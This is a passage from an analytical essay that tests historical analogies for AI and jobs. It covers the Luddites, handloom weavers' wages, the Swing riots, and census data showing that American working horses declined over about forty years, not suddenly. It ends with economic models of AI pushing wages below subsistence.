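The common correction applies the first kind to everyone. Lisle's view that the workers were asking whom the machines worked for fits Nottingham well. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, a collection of their letters and songs, also objects to calling them technophobes, and argues that the blockade and the price of food mattered and that machines were not the major threat to textile workers. That is fair for the three regions together. But Randall, who is just as sympathetic, describes the Yorkshire conflict as "much more directly that of man versus machine", and thinks the shearing frame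 was bound to destroy the croppers' trade. A hosier could meet the knitters' demands by paying the old price for a proper stocking, but even if a mill owner had paid the few people who ran the shearing frames very well, most of the croppers would still have had no work.

The correction has some merit even in Yorkshire. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson mentions earlier proposals to introduce the machines gradually while finding other work for the displaced men, or to tax machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on the unemployed. In Thompson's view, the Luddites were resisting the removal of old legal protections as much as the machines. But by 1812 Parliament had rejected the croppers' case, and the croppers were demanding that owners of shearing frames get rid of them.

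The Midlands knitters' demand for "fair terms" included objections to hosiers who employed women or workers who had not served a full apprenticeship, which modern admirers seldom mention. Women operated some of the frames the knitters smashed.

### The soldiers, the law and the hangings

People who retell the story often say that more soldiers faced the Luddites than Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal. Hobsbawm writes that the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites "greatly" exceeded Wellington's army of 1808. Wellington sailed from Ireland that July with between 9,000 and 10,000 men, so the claim is true of the force he set out with. But about 5,000 more joined him in Portugal within weeks, and by the summer of 1812 he commanded roughly 50,000. The figure of 12,000 for England may also be too low. Randall counts about 13,000 men under three generals and cites an estimate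 of 35,000 including local militia. These troops were also there to stop food riots and a feared rebellion, so their number is a better measure of the government's alarm than of the Luddites' strength.

The law of March 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death, but it covered only the knitting and lace trades. Until then, the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Nottingham's town clerk had warned the government that a harsher law would backfire, because his informants refused to give evidence that might hang someone. In March 1812, a court in Nottinghamshire convicted five men of offenses committed before the new law and transported them under the old one.

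The best-known executions took place at York in January 1813, but not under the new law. The authorities hanged seventeen men: three for murdering Horsfall, five for the attack on Rawfolds, and nine for robberies of weapons and money. The government did make frame-breaking a capital crime, and it did hang Luddites, but it is misleading to present the York hangings as a result of that law.

### What happened to the workers

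The croppers correctly predicted the end of their trade. Thompson quotes an 1817 petition in which they reported that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire had risen from 5 to 72 in eleven years. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some, leaving fewer than a quarter fully employed. The croppers were pleading their own case during a postwar slump, so the machines may not have caused all of that year's unemployment, but the trade never recovered.

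Much better figures exist for the handloom weavers of Lancashire. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use a wage series in which a weaver earned 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Adjusted for prices, weavers' income in 1820 was less than half its 1806 level and about a quarter of what it had been in the good years before 1800. According to a parliamentary committee, a weaver's weekly earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they were working six days of fourteen to sixteen hours.

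Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline, and Acemoglu and Johnson call the collapse of the weavers' wages "incontrovertible".

It is less certain that power looms caused the fall in weavers' pay. Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813, against some 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a hand loom. Yet piece rates (pay per length of cloth) had been falling since about 1800, partly because too many people had become weavers. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful, so weaving paid very well in the 1780s and 1790s, and it was easy to learn and cheap to start. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, and kept rising while pay collapsed. War and lost export markets lowered pay further.

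Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the power loom than this timing supports, at least for the years before 1815. The loom mattered more later. By the mid-1820s, one power loom could do up to seven and a half times the work of a hand loom, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, so weavers' pay could not recover. The weavers could not simply move into the factories either, because these employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820.

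The Midlands knitters stayed poor for decades, but new machinery was not the cause, because steam-powered knitting did not displace the hand frame until the second half of the nineteenth century.

### What happened to everyone else

The economic historian Robert Allen gave the name "Engels' pause" to the decades when British industry grew and wages did not keep up. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. By Allen's calculation, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123 percent while output per worker rose 90 percent.

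Some people dispute that there was a pause in wage growth. Acemoglu and Johnson list several estimates of how much real wages grew between 1770 and 1833. Gregory Clark's series shows growth of 40 percent and Charles Feinstein's shows 21 percent. A newer estimate from farm wages gives 8 or 13 percent, depending on the price index. An increase of 40 percent over 63 years is about half a percent a year, not far below the growth of output per worker in Allen's figures. If Clark is right, there was not much of a pause, but an increase of only 8 percent would mean that wages hardly grew in two generations.

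Much of the disagreement is about prices. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, and point out that Clark's later revisions do not answer Allen's detailed criticisms. They find that wages across the economy were roughly flat from the late 1700s to 1820 and probably did not start rising until the 1830s. The case for at least a shorter pause in wage growth is reasonable. Weavers lost out under every series, because their losses were far larger than the differences between the series.

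Wages also leave out a good deal of what people had to put up with. In parts of Manchester, 33 toilets served 7,095 people.

A weaver who was thirty in 1812 would have been nearly sixty by 1840, when Allen's pause ended, so the later gains came too late for him. A son born in 1812 would have been in his late thirties around 1850, when Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity became more widely shared. He could expect better pay in the second half of his working life, though probably after a hard start. The historian Jane Humphries studied more than 600 autobiographies of working men and found that boys began work younger in these decades than in those before or after. We can't tell from national averages whether a particular weaver's son got one of the better jobs, but by the time the son's own children were working, the gains were large and hard to dispute.

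### Did machine-breaking ever work?

Machine-breaking sometimes won workers better pay, mostly before the Luddites. Riots by weavers in the west of England in 1726–27 ended in a collective agreement that Parliament approved, and Northumberland miners who burned pit machinery in the 1740s got a sizable raise. The Midlands Luddites had some success too. Two weeks after the first attack in Arnold, a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices for proper stockings. In November, some hosiers added sixpence a pair for black silk hose, and the knitters published their thanks with a list of the firms that had signed.

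These agreements failed because nobody could enforce them. A hosier who ignored the agreed price could undercut those who kept to it. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate the trade and collected over 10,000 signatures within days, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812.

The Luddites found it harder to stop the use of machines. By early April 1812, most owners of small Yorkshire workshops with shearing frames had dismantled the machines or lost them to Luddite attacks. But the large mills kept using theirs under guard, so the small workshops had to compete with machine-finished cloth without machines of their own. In Lancashire, the Luddites destroyed one weaving factory and frightened the owners of another into giving up their looms, but won no concessions from other factories.

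Elsewhere, machine-breaking did cause delays. Shearmen in Wiltshire, who did the same work as the croppers, rioted in 1802. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that the town of Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, and complained that their number was now growing every day. Hobsbawm is sure that the riots delayed the machines there, which would mean a delay of about thirteen years.

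His best case is the Swing riots of 1830, named after another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Farm laborers across much of England burned barns and broke threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent in parishes with no sign of one.

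Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether places with machines were already more troubled. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not had more unrest before then. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots. The size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison gives less than half an extra riot per machine, while the soil method gives more than six. The link between machines and riots was also weaker near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work.

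The government put down the riots and commuted most of the 252 death sentences that courts passed. The laborers soon lost the raises they had won, but according to Hobsbawm, threshing machines did not return on anything like their old scale. His claim needs some caution because he gives no figures, and Caprettini and Voth study the causes of the riots, not what happened to the machines afterward.

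If it is right, the poorest and least organized of these workers had the most success against a machine, probably because their employers did not care much for it. Some farmers left their threshing machines out for the rioters to break, and magistrates recommended giving the machines up until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked them for it. Hobsbawm admits he cannot tell how much of the delay was due to the laborers and how much to the farmers. The owner of Rawfolds, by contrast, fought to keep his machines.

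### Is fear for jobs a fallacy?

Economists use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labor-saving machines cause lasting unemployment across the economy. They call it a fallacy because a machine that makes a product cheaper leaves customers with more money, which they spend on more of that product or on other things that somebody has to make. Schiff Sovereign's case against the AI doomsayers depends on this reasoning.

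Around 1700, for example, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of labor, and by about 1795 it took 300. Many former spinners became weavers, because all that yarn needed weaving, and for some twenty years weavers did very well. But when the power loom came next, no neighboring trade was growing fast enough to employ the people it displaced.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind and now thought it could. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress persuaded him, since he had rejected the same argument when another economist put it to him in 1817. But no record shows what changed his mind, and other historians think he still expected workers to gain in the long run.

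Acemoglu and Johnson explain how wages can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and new looms let four people make the same amount. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 25. But employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, and a fifth person may add very little. Workers gain only if something else raises the demand for them, such as sales growing so fast that the mill needs more people, or new kinds of work that machines cannot do. In Britain, such new work did not become widespread until after about 1850.

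The Luddite croppers said that shearing frames would destroy their trade, not that the frames would cause national unemployment. People who call job fears a fallacy usually argue against the claim about national unemployment, but the number of jobs in Britain in 1860 doesn't show whether the croppers were right about their trade. Similarly, a translator who expects AI to take most translation work may be right even if total employment never falls.

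Some people claim that AI will leave most of the population without paid work. The Luddites' history neither supports nor refutes this claim. Employment did recover, but through work that the machines of the time could not do, and the people who make this claim expect AI to be able to do the new work as well.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity from AI will not automatically benefit workers. They want AI that creates new tasks for people instead of only replacing them, and they think workers need bargaining power to get a share of the gains. *Industrial Revolution and AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, uses the weavers and Ricardo's change of mind to connect that history to AI.

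The history supports the point about new tasks better than the one about power. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together until 1824, so they had little power when wages were flat. But wages were rising well before 1867, when large numbers of working men first got the vote. Unions may have helped by then, but growing demand for labor can explain much of the rise without any change in who held power.

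### Will resistance to AI fail?

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes the most careful version of this argument. It does not call the Luddites stupid, and it accepts that the early industrial decades were miserable for many. It argues that they lost because far more people gained than were harmed. Few people were skilled textile workers, but everyone bought cloth. Similarly, AI may hurt junior lawyers while most people benefit from lower legal fees.

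Most people had no vote, and many in the affected districts sided with the Luddites, which undercuts this explanation's assumption that the winners had a say and used it against them. In a letter that Randall quotes, Nottingham's town clerk, who had informants, complained that almost everyone in the knitting trade was behind the Luddites "heart and soul". Neither of the men who died after the attack on Rawfolds worked in wool. Cheap cloth may have kept people elsewhere from caring much, but the Luddites lost to soldiers and to a Parliament that few people had elected.

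So the comparison with AI is weakest on political power, which the argument depends on. Lawyers, doctors and journalists can vote and have far more influence over governments than croppers did. Transformer concedes this, and that the disruption could be more severe this time, but still expects the backlash to be "ultimately fruitless". One reader who replied at Transformer thinks professionals' influence makes the old cases a poor guide.

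The article's wider evidence has the selection problem described earlier. Its examples are writing, the printing press, newspapers, radio, television, the internet and smartphones, which are all famous because they spread, so they can't show how often opposition stops a technology. The claim that very few groups of workers have managed to block one "entirely" and "in the long run" is probably true, but most people who oppose some use of AI would be glad of a partial or temporary block. Even a delay can matter to workers, since thirteen years without shearing frames was a large part of a Wiltshire shearman's working life.

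The strongest support for the pessimists comes from the small master dressers of Yorkshire. Many of them bought shearing frames only because the large mills were undercutting them, and smashing the small masters' frames did not stop the undercutting. A firm or country that gives up AI while its competitors keep it may be undercut in the same way. This would be a good argument to support the blog post's claim that cognitive workers won't stop AI, but it applies only to resistance in one place at a time. A rule that also bound the competitors would avoid the problem, as the knitters understood when they took their case to Parliament.

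## Did cars make horses obsolete, and how quickly?

Engines replaced nearly all of America's working horses, but the change took about forty years. Most of those horses were on farms, where the tractor mattered more than the car. Before the decline, horse numbers had grown for most of a century while engines improved.

### Jones's talk

Andy Jones of Anthropic gives a much shorter timetable in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 that he posted online that December. He dates the steam engine to 1700 and says engines improved by about 20 percent each decade for the next 200 years, making them nearly forty times as good. For the first 120 of those years, he says, "horses didn't notice at all". Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. He concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

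His next example is chess. Since 1985, computers have gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Jones says that a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000, and to lose 90 percent ten years later. At 50 points a year, that reversal would take about fifteen years, because a 90 percent score means a lead of about 380 points and the computer would have to gain twice that. But the example does show how steady progress can have sudden effects. An extra 50 points changes the results much more when the two sides are nearly level than when the computer is far behind.

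Worldwide spending on AI data centers has been doubling steadily, and Jones puts it at the equivalent of 2 percent of American GDP a year. He then describes his own job at Anthropic, where in 2024 he and other early employees were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. That December, Claude, the company's AI model, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of his cost.

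If Jones's colleagues lost the same share of questions, Claude took over about 3,200 a month from people. The other 27,000 or so were extra, presumably because there were more new hires and people ask more when answers are quick and easy to get. Jones notes that answering questions was only part of his job. He ends by hoping people will get "the two decades that horses did", though he expects a lot less.

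### What the counts show

Horses took about four decades to become obsolete. *Horses and Mules*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), lists census counts of farm animals by state going back to 1840. The table below gives the totals for the 48 adjoining states. It covers only farms, not towns or mines. The last column shows the share of pulling power on farms that came from tractors instead of animals, taken from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the tractor by two economists.

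| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Change since previous row | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | | |
| 1910 | 24.0 | +12% | |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% | 97% (1960) |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell 60 percent, from 18.89 million to 7.60 million. A 90 percent loss would have left 1.9 million animals in 1950, a quarter of the number farmers actually had. Even Illinois, which had one of the steepest declines, lost only 78 percent, and North Carolina lost 8 percent.

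Leaving out mules does not make the figure correct. According to *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, farms still had 9.3 million horses at the start of that year, 44 percent of the number in 1915. Adding town horses does not correct it either, because nearly all of them had gone before 1930.

Later in the talk, Jones says there were 25 million horses in 1920 and that 93 percent of them disappeared "not very long after". The 25 million is right for farms if it includes mules. But that population had fallen 70 percent by 1950 and 88 percent by 1959. A 93 percent loss would have left fewer than 1.8 million, which is below every count in the series. The fastest fall over about two decades was 79 percent, from 1940 to 1959.

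USDA's yearly estimates, which run a little higher than the census, put the peak for horses and mules on farms at 26.7 million in 1918. Horses alone peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, so people who give that year for the peak are right if they mean only horses. The number of mules kept rising until 1925. The combined total did not fall below half of its 1918 peak until 1943 (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*).

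Farms also lost a similar number of animals each decade: 6.3 million in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. On a graph, the decline is much closer to a straight line than to a sudden drop. The percentages in the table grow mainly because each decade's loss comes out of a smaller herd.

Some people who use horses in arguments about machines have given better dates. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post about AI, describes how the economist Wassily Leontief used the comparison in 1966 to warn about technology's effect on workers. The post gives the fall in the number of American horses between 1910 and 1960 as 85 percent, which is close to the census figures.

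### Why there were more horses in the railway age

Jones says horses were unaffected for 120 years, until 1820, and then skips to 1930. Between those dates, railways spread across the United States, and the number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920.

Economists call a machine a substitute for an animal if it lowers demand for the animal's work, and a complement if it raises that demand. Railways were both a substitute for horses and a complement to them. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who has written a paper using horses to warn about AI, explains that trains took over the long routes but increased the number of short ones, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station and only horses could take them.

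The second effect can outweigh the first, as a made-up example shows. Suppose horses haul 100 tons of goods a month between two towns sixty miles apart, which is 6,000 ton-miles of work. A railway takes over the route and cuts the price so much that traffic grows to 2,000 tons a month. If horses cart each ton three miles at each end, they now do 12,000 ton-miles of work, twice as much as before.

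Short hauls cannot explain most of the increase, though, because about seven in eight horses were on farms. The number of farm horses grew mainly because the amount of farmland did. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) puts the improved land on American farms at 113 million acres in 1850 and 503 million in 1920. Farmers used fewer animals per acre by the end of that period, with one work animal for every 23 acres instead of every 17. From Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, horses and mules increased from 0.7 million in 1860 to 7.8 million in 1920, which was 40 percent of the national increase. Horses were also replacing oxen, whose number fell by half between 1860 and 1890.

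The railway helped here too, since a farm in Kansas could not have sold much wheat in the East without one. But it was an indirect complement to horses, because it opened up land that farmers then needed horses to plow and did not make the horses better at plowing.

Some people at the time expected horses to disappear much sooner. Lowenstein mentions predictions that canals, railways and even bicycles would replace them. The forecasters were right that machines could eventually do the work of horses, but they did not foresee that replacing horses in some jobs would create so many other jobs for horses.

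### Trams, cars and trucks

The first large group of horses to lose their work pulled streetcars. American street railway companies used more than 100,000 horses and mules in 1882, according to the encyclopedia article *Railways, Urban, and Rapid Transit*. Electric trams replaced them within a few years. Horse-drawn lines shrank from 5,661 miles of track in 1890 to 259 miles in 1902, while the total length of track nearly tripled, according to the *Scientific American Reference Book* (Hopkins and Bond). New York's last horse-drawn streetcar ran in July 1917.

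Streetcars stopped using animals suddenly, but this hardly affected the number of horses. Streetcar animals were only a few percent of those in towns, and there was plenty of other hauling to do. The census counted 2.9 million horses outside farms in 1900 and 3.2 million in 1910.

Motor vehicles then quickly replaced town horses in general. Olmstead and Rhode cite figures showing that the number of horses and mules off farms fell 89 percent in fifteen years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The 1925 figure is a USDA official's estimate, but the land used to grow these animals' feed also shrank, from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930, which supports the estimate.

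Town horses therefore did go through a collapse like the one Jones describes, but it was over before 1930, his starting date, and they were only about one in eight of the total. Stories about the car tend to be set in cities, where the change was easiest to see. For example, Microsoft's history of the working horse dwells on the filth that New York's 120,000 horses produced in 1908. Those horses were less than half a percent of the country's horses and mules.

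Cars and trucks, as well as tractors, replaced horses on farms. Farmers had used horses to go to town and take their crops to market, and cars and trucks took over those trips. USDA estimated that in 1944 cars and trucks saved farmers 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel compared with the years around 1919. Tractors saved 0.94 billion hours of field work, plus 0.76 billion hours that people would have spent looking after animals. These are hours of human work, so they do not show how many horses each machine replaced, but the car clearly played a large part in the decline of farm horses.

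### Why the tractor took decades

Only 3.6 percent of American farms had a tractor in 1920. The share rose to 23 percent in 1940 and 47 percent in 1950. By 1954, farms had 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Lowenstein's turning point of around 1920 is therefore too early for field work. He thinks that by then machines could do almost anything better than a horse, although he adds that the roads, trucks and harvesting machines took longer to arrive.

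The first gasoline tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous machines modeled on steam plows. They could pull a plow or a harrow across an empty field, but they could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, or power the moving parts of a towed machine. A farmer who bought one still needed horses for the rest of the year's work, and had to feed them while the tractor did the plowing.

Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and in January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops, and it had a power takeoff, a rotating shaft that drives towed equipment. Older standard tractors fell from 92 percent of American sales in 1925 to 4 percent in 1940. One manufacturer introduced rubber tires on its new models in 1932. Rubber tires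 made tractors much better at hauling and let farmers use them on fields that were far apart.

Smaller improvements to tractors mattered too. Roy Bainer, who used an early tractor as a young man and became a prominent agricultural engineer, remembered that before air filters improved, his machines lost power and needed engine work within a year. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms could not manage without horses until the early 1940s. In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

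Larger farms bought tractors first, since they could spread the cost over more acres. Using state figures from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8 percent. Owning a tractor also led farmers to look for more land to use it on. In a 1916 study in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded their farms, by 120 acres on average. Owners of small farms could plow for their neighbors for a fee, and around 1920 at least 40 percent of tractors did some work of this kind.

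But the growth of farms explains only about 8 percent of the spread of tractors in this model. The falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains another 22 percent. Most of the rest shows up only as a change over time, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute largely to better machines. This is plausible given how quickly farmers switched to each new design, but the model does not measure quality directly.

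Each tractor sold also made it a little cheaper to keep farming with horses, because the prices of both horses and feed fell. Factories could make fewer tractors when demand dropped, but the horses that tractors replaced still existed, so their price fell until somebody found them worth keeping. After adjusting for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and at the peak in 1915 horses and mules used 93 million acres of cropland. When a tractor replaced a team of horses, the farmer could use that land to grow food, which pushed down the price of crops, including those fed to the remaining horses.

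This effect was strongest in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved since 1920 because farms and cities in the North needed fewer of them. Tractor dealers in California took horses as part payment and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market. Southern farms were also small, and landowners who needed many workers to pick cotton in the fall had a reason to keep them busy with mules in the spring. These conditions help explain why North Carolina had nearly as many horses and mules in 1950 as in 1930.

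The Great Depression further delayed the switch from horses to tractors. Tractor makers hardly cut their prices while other prices fell, so for a few years in the 1930s farmers bred more horses again.

### How sudden was it?

Horse breeders cut back long before most of the horses were gone. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q" after a similar measure economists use for factories. When the ratio falls below one, breeding another horse loses money. It dropped sharply in the early 1920s, and so did the number of foals. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. In 1931 the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million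 foals farmers needed each year to maintain their stock.

The herd shrank slowly because horses live a long time. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935, as farmers kept using the animals they had without replacing them. In the mid-1920s, horses and mules still supplied most of the pulling power in use on farms, but from then on they made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power farmers added each year, except in the worst of the Depression.

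This is the best evidence for Jones's claim that the change was sudden. People deciding whether to invest in horses changed their minds within about ten years, a shift that isn't visible in a count of living horses. But breeders began cutting back before the tractor could match the horse. Foal numbers were already falling in the late 1910s, years before the Farmall could weed a row of corn. The tractor only had to do some jobs well enough to lower the price of a horse below the cost of raising one.

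How quickly horses became obsolete depends on the work they did. Electric trams replaced streetcar horses in about twelve years, mostly in the 1890s. Motor vehicles replaced most other town horses between 1910 and 1925. Breeding for farms collapsed between about 1915 and 1925, but the number of farm horses took until about 1960 to fall by nearly 90 percent. The 1930s and 1940s were the middle of this decline, and nothing unusual happened to horses in 1930.

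### The last working horses

By the 1950s, the horses that remained on farms did little work. In a 1956 survey that Csorba describes, about a third of farms had horses or mules that did at least one day's farm work that year. On two-thirds of those farms, the animals worked fewer than ten days. They mostly pulled light equipment such as planters and cultivators, on small farms without a tractor. Counting horses therefore makes the end of horse labor look slower than it was, at least in the last years.

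Many farmers were fond of their horses and kept them after buying a tractor. In 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, so most of the rest probably died of old age. By 1956, the slaughterhouses were taking almost half, mostly for dog and cat food.

Americans still have millions of horses. A government survey in 1999 found 5.3 million horses and related animals, and farms had more of them than in 1960. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* explains that other counts from around that time vary widely, partly because many horses live in places that do not qualify as farms. The 2002 farm census found 3.7 million, while an industry group estimated 9.2 million for 2003. Even the higher number is about a third of the 1910 total.

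Almost all of these animals are kept for recreation, so the recovery since 1960 doesn't contradict the popular version's main claim, that machines ended the demand for horses as workers. Farms got nearly all their pulling power from animals in 1910 and 97 percent of it from tractors in 1960, and no new kind of work restored the demand for horses.

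## Are people in the position the horses were in?

People are not in the horses' position at present. Most can still earn more than it costs them to live, and unlike horses, they own property and vote. But no economic law guarantees that human work will stay valuable enough to live on, including comparative advantage, a common reply to the horse comparison.

### The argument since Leontief

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, returned to the comparison with horses several times after 1966. His fullest version is a chapter from 1983, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He accepts that machines had raised wages for 200 years, because engines replaced muscle but still needed people to control them, which made people's minds more valuable. He expected computers to reverse this by replacing mental work too. He argued that displaced workers will not necessarily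 find other jobs, just as displaced horses could not always have found other productive work. Lower wages might delay the machines, as smaller oat rations might have delayed the tractor, but only for a time, because engineers can keep improving tractors and a horse's rations can't be cut below what it needs to live.

So far Leontief has been wrong about people. In 1982 he wrote that human labor would probably not remain the "principal factor of production" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss*, 2016). American unemployment was above 10 percent that year. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that it has mostly been far lower since, and that median wages have not fallen.

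In a draft of *A Farewell to Alms*, a book published the next year, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) observes that the number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, and that engines then displaced them quickly. He writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage "did not pay their feed". He argues that unskilled people did much better because they are dexterous, are good at dealing with other people, and began having fewer children, which kept labor scarce. He warns that cheaper computing could remove the first two advantages.

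In 2015, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee, brought the comparison to a wider audience. They answer that people probably won't, and say Leontief "missed a number of important differences", such as the vote. This is unfair to Leontief, who had already written in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defense budget. He used horses to show what the market would do if left alone, and he wanted governments to respond with shorter working hours and income payments.

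### The upkeep condition

The argument depends on owners keeping horses for work only while the work is worth more than the cost of keeping them. A horse is worth breeding only if its work also covers the cost of raising it. This comparison applies to the last horse added, not the average one, so some horses can still be worth keeping when most are not.

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose a horse works 200 days a year and each day's work is worth $1, so it earns $200 a year. Its feed costs $100 and its stable and care cost $40, so the farmer keeps it. Then a dealer offers a tractor that does the work of ten horses for $4.50 a day, including the cost of buying it. The farmer can now get a horse's daily work for 45 cents. The horse is as strong as before, but a year of its work is now worth $90, which is less than the cost of its feed.

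Feed would fall below $100 as tractors replaced horses, because demand for hay would drop. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. If feed drops to $55, the horse's work pays for its feed again, but not for the stable and care as well. After a reader objected that cheaper feed should have saved the horses, the post's author suggested that these other costs explain why it didn't.

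Suppose a clerk works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour, in a place where bare subsistence costs $15,000 a year. Then software arrives that does the same work for $5 an hour. No employer will pay the clerk more than that, so the clerk can still get a job, but a full year's work brings in only $10,000, which isn't enough to live on. To survive on wages alone, the clerk needs $7.50 an hour, so either some other job must pay that much or the machines must also bring the cost of subsistence down to $10,000.

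The condition largely decided how many horses there would be, but for people it decides only whether wages are enough to live on. Nobody owns a clerk, and a clerk may have savings, a pension or a vote.

### How cheap and how plentiful?

Three things have to be true before most people end up like the clerk. Machines must be able to do nearly all paid work. Replacing an hour of human work must cost less than a worker needs to earn per hour to survive. And machines must be plentiful, because if there are only a few, their owners will use them for the most valuable jobs and leave the rest to people.

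Pascual Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, finds in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that when computers can do everything, a wage can't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If copying an hour of a clerk's work takes ten units of computing power at 50 cents each, the clerk's wage can't stay above $5 an hour.

The number of machines can also grow much faster than the number of people. A commenter on *What about the horses*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. That estimate leaves out the chips, which are still scarce. Restrepo cites figures of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁵ for a human brain, so eight billion brains would have roughly 8,000 times the computers' capacity. The comparison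 is crude, since a program may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, but it suggests that there are not yet enough machines to replace people.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how a flood of AI workers could lower pay. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. His starting point is a standard equation for total output:

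Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls when L rises and nothing else changes.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and the wage is $20. If AI multiplies the labor supply by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls to about $8. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to $20. But suppose output also depends on land, which nobody can make more of, and b is 0.3. Then a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital cuts the wage to $10, unless better technology offsets the fall.

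Barnett expects technology to make up the difference for many years, then to slow down as it nears physical limits. He guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The equation does not produce these estimates.

Restrepo is more hopeful about wages. He shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce things, workers as a group cannot earn less than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and work for what they used to earn. Some would still lose while others gained. The argument fails if the zone has to buy land or energy that AI companies have made expensive. Restrepo thinks AI would also increase the supply of both, which would limit the damage. He and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about whether land and energy will run short before technology can compensate.

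### Does comparative advantage protect people?

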